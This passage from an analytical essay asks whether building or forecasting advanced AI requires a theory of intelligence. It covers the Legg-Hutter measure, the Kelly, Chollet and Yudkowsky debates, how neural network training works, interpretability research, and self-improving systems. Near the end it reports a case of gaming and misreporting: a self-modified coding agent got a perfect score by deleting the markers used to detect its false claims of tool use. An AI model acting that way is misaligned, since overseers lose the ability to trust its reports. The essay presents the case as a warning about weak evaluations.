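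To get a single score, they have to combine performance in infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others. They give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. There is also a polynomial that fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but people who write intelligence tests mark 58 wrong. The formula is:

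Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that respects the cap and that a computer could simulate. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across these environments, with the weight halving for each extra bit of complexity. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

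The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

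Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely although no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. A practical test would have to sample environments and use some computable substitute for K. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called it "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter didn't know how well people would score, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

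The score also depends on the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. An environment may have a short description in one language and a long one in another. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change which of two agents scores higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), however, calls the measure "entirely subjective" and shows that a bad choice of machine can make even AIXI behave terribly.

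The choice of universal machine matters more for AIXI than for a pure predictor, because AIXI also acts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a system that only predicts a sequence will make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes if the machine is changed, since each new symbol corrects it. An agent, however, learns only about the actions it tries. If its machine gives "every action but this one leads to disaster" a very short description, the agent may never try anything else and never find out that it was wrong. Requiring a "natural" machine doesn't settle the choice, because judging which machines are natural requires another machine to compare them with.

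Some critics reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula is still a serious response to the claim that nobody can define intelligence, but it isn't a theory of the mind because it doesn't explain how intelligence arises or what would produce more of it. AIXI doesn't provide that explanation either, since running it would take infinite computation.

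Builders can manage without an agreed measure of intelligence, though Legg and Veness thought that without a more precise definition, the search for general intelligence would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Forecasters need an agreed measure more urgently, because they have to specify the event whose date they are predicting. Several researchers have therefore proposed operational definitions, based on what a system must be able to do. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by the proportion of skilled adults they outperform across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition and compares a system's scores with those of a well-educated adult. On this test, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored about a quarter of the marks,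 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little over half.

Neither definition requires a theory of why the abilities go together. But different definitions give different dates, and a system might pass a broad test without being much good at AI research. Testing a system's ability to do AI research directly would make more sense for someone interested in an intelligence explosion.

### How intelligence grows, and where it stops

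An intelligence explosion might be possible even though no agent can score above 1 on Legg and Hutter's scale. Hutter explains why using worlds that contain only games. In a world of noughts and crosses, a player who never loses can't improve, so intelligence stops increasing at that point however fast the computers become. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no feasible computer could carry it out, so players in a chess world could keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

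Whether this approach to a limit looks explosive depends partly on the scale. If a program's score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, the gains look small. Measured as 1/(1 − score), the same results are 10, 100 and 1,000, and they rise without limit as the score approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but adds that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives. To settle the question, we would need to know what a given gain enables the agent to do, which a graph of scores doesn't show.

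Hutter doubts that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence, and sees no good argument that they are near even the limit of what biology could produce, but he says he cannot rule it out. The existence of a maximum is therefore very weak evidence about takeoff speed, because the maximum could be just above the best human mind, which would prevent an explosion, or far enough above it to allow a very large one.

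*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by roughly a tenth. Engineers can use regularities like this to decide what to build next, even without knowing why they hold. But nobody has a comparably precise law relating this error to the ability to do original research.

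Of the four missing theories, forecasters most need this one. With it, they could work out how much more computing power or ingenuity human-level AI requires, which bears on its arrival date, and how much harder each later improvement would be, which largely determines takeoff speed. Sandberg's idea of finding bounds on superhuman minds is a way to get part of the answer without the whole theory.

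### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The discussion so far has assumed that "more intelligence" means something. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium. He compares the usual picture of intelligence, in which mice, apes, people and machines stand on successive rungs, to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Biologists abandoned that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He thinks of a mind as a bundle of abilities and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase.

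He also thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a specialist. He expects hundreds of new kinds of machine mind, many of them better than ours in some respects. He notes that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity we know of are finite, and asks why we could not be the limit of intelligence.

Kelly's point about measurement is sound, and it counts against any graph with "intelligence" on one axis, but it weakens the argument for an explosion much less. Chalmers showed that the argument can rest on a single narrower ability. A machine that was better than all human researchers at designing AI would be enough, even if some animals were better than it at other tasks. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one. The argument from finite quantities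 is weak because, as already noted, a limit could be anywhere.

Kelly's stronger objection is to "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. However clever physicists are, they will learn nothing new about some particles without building a collider. Biologists who study ageing have to wait for cells to age. Kelly says that inventing better minds also takes experiments, data and trial and error. If so, an AI a thousand times faster than a person would not make progress a thousand times faster. The need for experiments would slow an explosion, but how much depends on how long AI experiments take, and researchers can run those on computers.

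Kelly concedes at the end that the chance of a "singularity" is above zero because we know so little about what intelligence is, though he thinks it very unlikely. The concession is reasonable, but it somewhat weakens his conclusion, because if we know too little about intelligence to measure it, we can't be very confident about its limits.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a related case the same year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence.

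Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence is specialised for being human. Yudkowsky answers that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row is no evidence about the next toss. Our world has patterns, so some methods are plainly more general in it than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), converges on the bias of any coin. A person can do this roughly and also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky is clearly right on this argument, and Legg and Hutter had already made the technical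 point that the theorem doesn't apply to a measure that gives environments unequal weight.

Chollet also argues that a brain is useless without a body, an upbringing and a culture. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned neither reading nor mathematics, so he concludes that improving the brain alone achieves little. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience, but says it may not need much. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human play in three days. So in at least one field, a program can quickly replace a culture's accumulated knowledge. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without any physical experiments. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and science, though Kelly's collider example suggests one between fields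 that need physical experiments and fields that don't.

As further evidence, Chollet notes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve every outstanding problem. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are nearly the same size and have the same basic design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzee hasn't built a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply defeats Chollet's inference, though it doesn't establish how much a superhuman brain could achieve.

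Chollet thinks civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, designs AI and has been improving itself for a long time. Science creates feedback by producing better tools for research, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half-century. Each improvement creates new bottlenecks, such as longer training and narrower specialisation. He therefore expects AI to join a steady process of improvement that is already under way.

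Yudkowsky objects that the world economy also feeds on its own output and has grown exponentially. He doubts that many minds working together are as powerful as Chollet supposes. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster. Even if waiting for experiments reduced the gain to a factor of 50, an illustrative figure that nobody had measured, that would be a very large change.

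He concedes that Chollet is broadly right about recent science, but he blames bureaucracy and thinks a single machine mind would avoid the problem. That may be so, but another explanation is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If that is correct, AI researchers will face the same problem. Exponential economic growth doesn't settle the matter, because the number of people working also grew. Neither writer had a theory that could show which explanation was right, and takeoff speed depends heavily on the answer.

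In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet later defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. On this view, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games may be skilled without being very intelligent. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would count even an impossibly large table of prepared answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at designing machines, however they became good at it, so Legg and Hutter's measure seems more relevant. But research consists largely of problems nobody has practised, so efficiency in Chollet's sense should also matter a great deal.

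To test his idea, Chollet made a set of visual puzzles called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few worked examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new case. AI systems have since solved nearly all of the first version. Willison, a programmer, quotes Chollet on his weblog describing it as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". A system that fails is missing something important, but passing doesn't show how far above the minimum a system is.

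The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would prefer to drop intelligence from the discussion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They say AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have brains much like those of their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better tools and knowledge. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

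Narayanan and Kapoor also divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the work of persuading law firms to use the tool. Diffusion is usually slow, which gives society time to adjust, so there is good reason to expect AI to transform law firms and hospitals gradually. This argument is weaker for a feedback loop inside AI companies, because they can adopt their own inventions at once.

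A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that benchmarks often fail to measure real usefulness and that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. But it argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI resembles past technologies, because very unusual effects could still follow. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* takes the comparison with the Industrial Revolution further. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and it is hard to say what they would move to if machines replaced that as well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and become more powerful by using AI as a tool. This depends on people still being needed for the most important work, including AI research, and predicting how long they will be needed requires knowing how machine abilities grow.

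## Whether building an intelligent machine requires understanding the mind

Premise 2 of the objection from lack of theory is that builders need a theory of the mind. If it is false, the objection remains only as a claim about forecasting. The best-known defence of the premise dates from 2011. In 2012, a neural network trained on about a million photographs won the main image-recognition contest, and most AI researchers soon changed their methods.

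### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011 in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity in about 2045. Kurzweil based the date on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, reprints long extracts from both sides.

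Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but objected that Kurzweil's law only describes past trends, which could end. They also thought better hardware would not be enough, because a faster computer only runs the same program sooner. A singularity would require more capable programs, and they wrote that creating these "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They thought science had barely begun to provide that understanding.

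They doubted that science could provide it by 2045, because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its parts, so each level of explanation leads to a more complicated one. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Progress is also irregular. One of their examples was the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons, whose timing nobody could have predicted. Exponential growth in computing is therefore no reason to expect exponential growth in brain science.

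Allen and Greaves thought that copying a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy because the diagram doesn't show how the parts work together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves have the stronger argument, as the roundworm's wiring diagram shows. But the knowledge they were asking for, of how the parts behave, is much less than a theory of the mind.

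AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument so that the software could come from a detailed science of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from creating something equivalent from scratch. The last route doesn't require a science of the brain, so this version of the argument makes a weaker claim than premise 2. Allen and Greaves dismissed that route because AI research seemed far from succeeding, was not improving exponentially, and would run into a complexity brake of its own. AI Impacts objects that they didn't measure how far either field had to go or how fast it was moving. Without such measurements, we can't tell whether researchers will succeed by a given date, even if progress is slow and much work remains.

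### Kurzweil's reply and the neural code

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual inventions and the overall price of computing. A technology such as the vacuum tube reaches its limits, but researchers then look harder for a replacement, and the broader trend continues.

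Kurzweil argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The genome contains the brain's design, which he estimated at only tens of millions of bytes. That is too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately, so the same patterns must repeat many times. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units with much the same structure. Experience adds a great deal more information, but an AI system can also learn from experience.

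This limits how much there is to discover about the brain's design, but it doesn't show how hard the discovery will be. A one-page encrypted letter may take years to decipher. The Al Fin post accused Kurzweil of reasoning that because people have solved hard problems before, they will solve every hard problem to come. That criticism fits the argument about vacuum tubes, but it is a little unfair when applied to the argument about the genome.

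Kurzweil agreed with Allen and Greaves more than the exchange suggests. He wrote that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted scientists to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then to use what they learned in AI. He mentioned only in passing that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", but that remark matters more for premise 2 than the rest of his reply.

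The science writer John Horgan was more specific and thought the missing piece was the neural code. *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (Horgan, 2008) defines it as the set of rules that turns the electrical and chemical pulses of brain cells into perceptions, memories, decisions and thoughts. Nobody has deciphered it. A scientist who records a brain's pulses is therefore like someone who hears Morse code without knowing the alphabet, and it's hard to see how such a person could write new messages.

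The argument applies to transferring a particular person's thoughts to a computer or writing a program that follows the brain's own rules, but not to building a system with different internal signals, which doesn't need to use our code. Horgan himself was cautiously optimistic that scientists would decipher the code within a few decades. He expected it to resemble quantum mechanics, which lets physicists predict and control matter very precisely while leaving much of it puzzling. "If we can control our minds, who cares if we still cannot comprehend them?" he asked. An engineer could take the same attitude to machines.

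### Designers who did not wait for a theory

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem argued in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that engineers could build a mind they did not understand. He adopted the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea of an "intelligence amplifier", which would increase mental power as a crane increases physical power, and imagined one with an IQ of 10,000. Its designer would have to make something cleverer than himself. This seems impossible if he must first write down everything the machine will do, because his own understanding would then limit it.

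Lem thought building an intelligence amplifier was impossible only if the theory had to come first. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes a passage in which he suggested treating the amplifier as a "black box", a device whose inner workings nobody knows and whose results are all that matter. He compared the usual engineer to a man who refuses to jump a ditch until he has calculated the force of gravity, the strength of his muscles and the workings of his cerebellum. A different sort of engineer simply jumps, and his brain solves the problem even though he couldn't write down a single equation for it.

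As evidence that this could work, Lem pointed to evolution, which had already done it without any understanding. He preferred evolution's "language" to ours because "it constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". As discussed above, that success may have taken a great deal of luck. Lem also admitted that engineers couldn't wait for another evolution, and he had no clear alternative. One of his examples of a device made from parts nobody understands was a colony of single-celled animals that had swallowed iron powder and could be steered with a magnet. Brown credits him with anticipating the deep learning revolution. That is generous, but Lem did pick out one promising candidate, the perceptron.

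I. J. Good's lecture to an audience at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), described the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented a few years earlier. It had a grid of sensors, random connections from the sensors to a layer of simple units, and outputs that the experimenter could reinforce when they were right. A programmer could define squares and circles exactly and write a program to tell them apart, but Rosenblatt wanted to avoid this. According to Good, he wanted a machine that could discriminate between classes of stimuli "even without previous understanding on our part of the nature of the various classes".

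Good pointed out that someone might imitate intelligence without knowing accurately what it is, by copying the brain's structure without understanding it. He also thought that random connections could solve some design problems "by simply evading them", since a large enough random network will already contain whatever circuits it turns out to need. He compared teaching people to swim by throwing them into the water with starting from lessons in hydrodynamics, and recalled that one of the best swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent boy, couldn't explain what he was doing.

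Good preferred a middle course, and he wasn't sure that Rosenblatt had found it. Rosenblatt had said that his new mathematical work replaced his old work but was itself wrong, and he had not yet properly reported his experiments. The early perceptron turned out to be very limited, because Rosenblatt had no good way to train more than one layer of connections. A builder who wanted to specify how a machine learns, but not what it learns, needed a better training method.

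### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the calculation gives good answers. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies any number it receives by w. The builder wants it to answer 6 when it receives 2. If w starts at 1, it answers 2. The builder measures the error as the square of the difference, (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how quickly the error changes as w changes. Here the slope is −16, so increasing w will reduce the error. The training program then moves w a small distance in the helpful direction:

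new w = w − η × slope

The builder chooses the step size, η. If it is 0.05, w becomes 1.8, the network's output is 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. After ten such steps, w is about 2.99 and the output is almost exactly 6, although nobody gave the program the correct weight of 3.

A large language model has billions of weights, but its builders train it in much the same way. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the one that came next. This is zero when p is 1 and very large when p is close to 0. Backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, works backwards through the calculation to find the slope of the error for every weight at once. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly and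 repeats the process with more text, over trillions of words.

Builders then often add reinforcement learning. The network attempts mathematical problems or programming tasks, another program checks the results, and training makes the network more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. The builders need a way to recognise a correct answer, but they don't need to know which steps will produce one.

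The builder of a neural network supplies its layout, the data or tasks, a measure of error, and a rule for changing the weights. I. J. Good had described learning in almost these terms. He said that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience and tends to improve it. The aim and the method of improvement have to be explicit, but the improved procedure may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

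People who build AI systems know a great deal, including statistics, optimisation and how to run thousands of chips together. They also borrowed a few facts from brain science, though these fall far short of a theory of the mind. The idea of a network of simple connected units came from a simplified picture of neurons, and studies of vision in cats influenced the layout of the first networks that were good at recognising images.

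Researchers disagree about how much the resulting networks resemble brains. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks and are wired quite differently. Others point to similarities in behaviour. Antikythera's *Ourselves* recounts that researchers in 2018 used slightly altered pictures to make image-recognition networks make bizarre errors, which many people took as proof that the networks saw nothing like animals do. In 2022 other researchers found that similar pictures could mislead the visual system of primates to the same degree. Either view counts against Premise 2. If the networks are unlike brains, their abilities didn't require a copy of the brain, and if they are like brains, the resemblance came mainly from training, without anyone first working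 out how brains see.

### What trained systems could do by 2026

Two series of test results show how far this method had gone by late 2026. The first comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles. The solver enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5% when it released the test in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the Foundation uses to connect models to the games. It scored 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of what the model had done, so the result depends heavily on the setup.

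The other series comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5% of them when the test appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch considered the test too easy to be useful. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many of the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but those changes couldn't account for most of the rise.

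Nobody discovered a theory of the mind between these dates. This refutes any version of premise 2 on which machines can't learn unfamiliar games or do difficult mathematics until scientists understand how people do so. It doesn't refute the premise as stated, which concerns machines that can do everything AI researchers do. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. A defender of Allen and Greaves could still say that only the remaining abilities need a theory. But this claim is much less natural than the original, and the defender should explain which abilities these are and why they differ from the ones that didn't need a theory.

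### Explanation after construction

A field of research called interpretability tries to find out how trained networks work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had released the previous year. If building such models had required a theory, their builders could presumably already explain how they work.

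A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each word or part of a word, and later layers add to it. Only the last list translates directly into a prediction. To read the earlier lists, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to h at a given layer would alter the final lists, both for the current word and for later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying h by J, and then applying the model's usual method for turning numbers into words, gives a ranked list:

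lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for converting them into scores for words, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the numbers would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention an idea from the requirements of one particular sentence.

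In one test they asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote only the numbers, the lists contained words about thought and consciousness, along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other tests the method showed the model identifying a bug in some code and working out a protein's function from its sequence.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of internal states that small combinations of these words can describe. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Only a few of the words were strongly active at once, and the J-space played this role mainly in the middle layers. These features resemble the brain's workspace as global workspace theory describes it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global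 workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) found several close similarities with the human workspace, discussed their limits, and proposed further tests.

The workspace emerged as training reduced the model's error, without anyone programming it in. This presumably happened because it helps to store an intermediate result once, in a form that many later calculations can use. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything the theory describes. In the brain, the workspace depends on signals that loop back, whereas the effect they measured occurs in a single forward pass through the network. Their method also gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only ideas that correspond to a single word or part of a word.

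Researchers had made similar discoveries before. *J-Space* (2026), a rather sceptical article on the Hugging Face website, reports that Anthropic's researchers had earlier traced hidden steps of reasoning, and the planning of rhymes in poetry, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each case, researchers discovered part of how the system worked after engineers had built it and the public had used it. These explanations are still fragmentary. Builders have kept improving artificial minds even though we lack an adequate theory of them, as we do of human minds.

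Such explanations, once found, can help builders. If a model's silent reasoning uses ideas that it is ready to express, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new ideas from the J-space. A partial theory had led them to a training method that might have taken much longer to find by trial and error.

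### Whether something essential is missing

Some prominent researchers think this kind of training leaves out things that minds have. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a system trained to predict text doesn't acquire a proper model of the physical world, and that without one it can't plan as people and animals do. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still didn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. His alternative, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), has separate modules for perception, predicting the results of actions, judging how bad a result would be, and choosing what to do.

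LeCun would also train most of this system by reducing error. He has borrowed some ideas from psychology about how people plan, but the system would learn its model of the world without anyone writing it. If he is right, builders need a better design and a better objective. That could delay human-level AI by years, but it isn't the delay that premise 2 describes.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closer to the premise. In old slides for a talk called *The atoms of neural computation*, he wrote that computers were getting exponentially better in narrow fields such as chess, but with "very little progress" towards strong AI. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued that networks trained on data generalise poorly to unfamiliar cases. He wanted builders to add explicit symbols and rules, prior knowledge, and models of how people understand a situation, all informed by cognitive science.

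Recent results count against the claim of very little progress, though Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra amounted to general intelligence. He may be right that something is missing, but builders could find it in several ways. Networks for recognising images drew partly on neuroscience. Engineers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to make machine translation better and faster, and they kept it because it scored well. Marcus's argument gives builders a reason to study the mind, but it doesn't show that they will fail if they don't.

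### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved the stronger result that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). This means, roughly, that the work grows so fast as the problem gets larger that no realistic computer could finish it. They conclude that any AI systems engineers produce in the near future are "at best decoys", and they would rather use computer models to test theories of human thought.

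Their proof concerns an engineer who can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. She wants a program, A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) can be very small, and it can shrink as n, the size of the situation, increases, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. The engineer's method doesn't have to succeed every time. If this easy version of the task is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a person must be too.

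The proof that learning human behaviour from examples is intractable relies on a problem that computer scientists already believe to be hard. Someone receives a collection of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. Suppose an engineer had a reliable, efficient method for learning human behaviour from examples. She could apply it to these inputs and answers. If it produced a program that beat the coin, the first possibility would be true, and if it didn't, the second would be. Her method would then solve the hard problem efficiently, so if that problem is as hard as computer scientists believe, no such method can exist.

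Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this reasoning. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and photographs contain objects made of parts. A method might exploit such structure and fail on data without it. If the method has to work on any data, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions can't be learned, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

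He also points out that the same proof would work if "image recognition" replaced human-level AI throughout, though networks have been good at recognising images since 2012. The example shows that the proof depends little on anything specific to human thought, although success on one collection of pictures can't refute a result about how work grows with the size of a problem. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, described the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But builders always make such assumptions when they choose a network's layout, and some layouts suit some kinds of data very well.

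Guerzhoy considers one way to repair the proof, which is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so examples of their behaviour must include some that no machine could learn to predict. He replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper. If the examples include their written steps, learning may become much easier. A repair would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which is a problem for the sceptic because such a definition would supply much of the theory of the mind that nobody has. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave as people do, and he agrees that nothing shows human-level AI to be inevitable.

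Even if the argument were repaired, it might not rule out an intelligence explosion, because an explosion doesn't require machines to design other machines as humans do. Reinforcement learning already rewards networks for correct answers, whether or not the networks reached them as a human would.

### Whether a self-improving system would need a theory

A theory might still become necessary once machines start to improve themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own program only after proving that the change would help it achieve its goals. Such a machine would need something like a theory of itself, but nobody knows how to find the required proofs for most interesting changes.

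Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested changes instead of requiring proof that they would help. They started with a programming assistant made up of a language model and some software around it. The assistant proposed changes to that software, and the researchers' system tested each new version on real programming tasks and kept those that worked as starting points for more changes. The proportion of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The language model itself stayed the same, so this was a narrow kind of self-improvement, but it took place entirely by trial and error.

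Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used a similar process to search for better algorithms. One of its discoveries sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by about 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so the system slightly sped up the production of its own successors without anyone having to understand why Gemini can write programs.

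I. J. Good called an ordinary improvement in a procedure learning, and an improvement in the method of improving it "learning of type II", with further types above that. Each type needs only experience and some tendency for changes to help. But Good noticed that it was difficult for a machine to recognise that it had improved. He knew of a mathematical criterion for simple problems, such as sorting points into clusters. He thought a criterion for more general problems was not easy to find, and suggested that the machine would need some measure of how simple its hypotheses were.

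Trial and error works only as well as the test used to select the successes. Zhang and colleagues found this when they asked their system to reduce cases where the assistant falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false claims. A self-improving system that relied on such scores might keep raising them without getting better at research.

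The difficulty of measuring improvement depends on what the system is trying to improve. Speed is easy to measure. So is skill at Go, because a new version can play thousands of games against the old one, however good both become. It is much harder to measure whether a system chooses promising research questions, since the answer may take months of experiments. Tests that people write also stop being informative once systems solve nearly every problem in them, as happened with FrontierMath. A theory that predicted which changes would work could replace many expensive trials. A system without such a theory could still improve, but it would need a way to tell good research from bad at levels beyond those any human examiner had reached.

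## Whether the arrival date can be forecast without a theory

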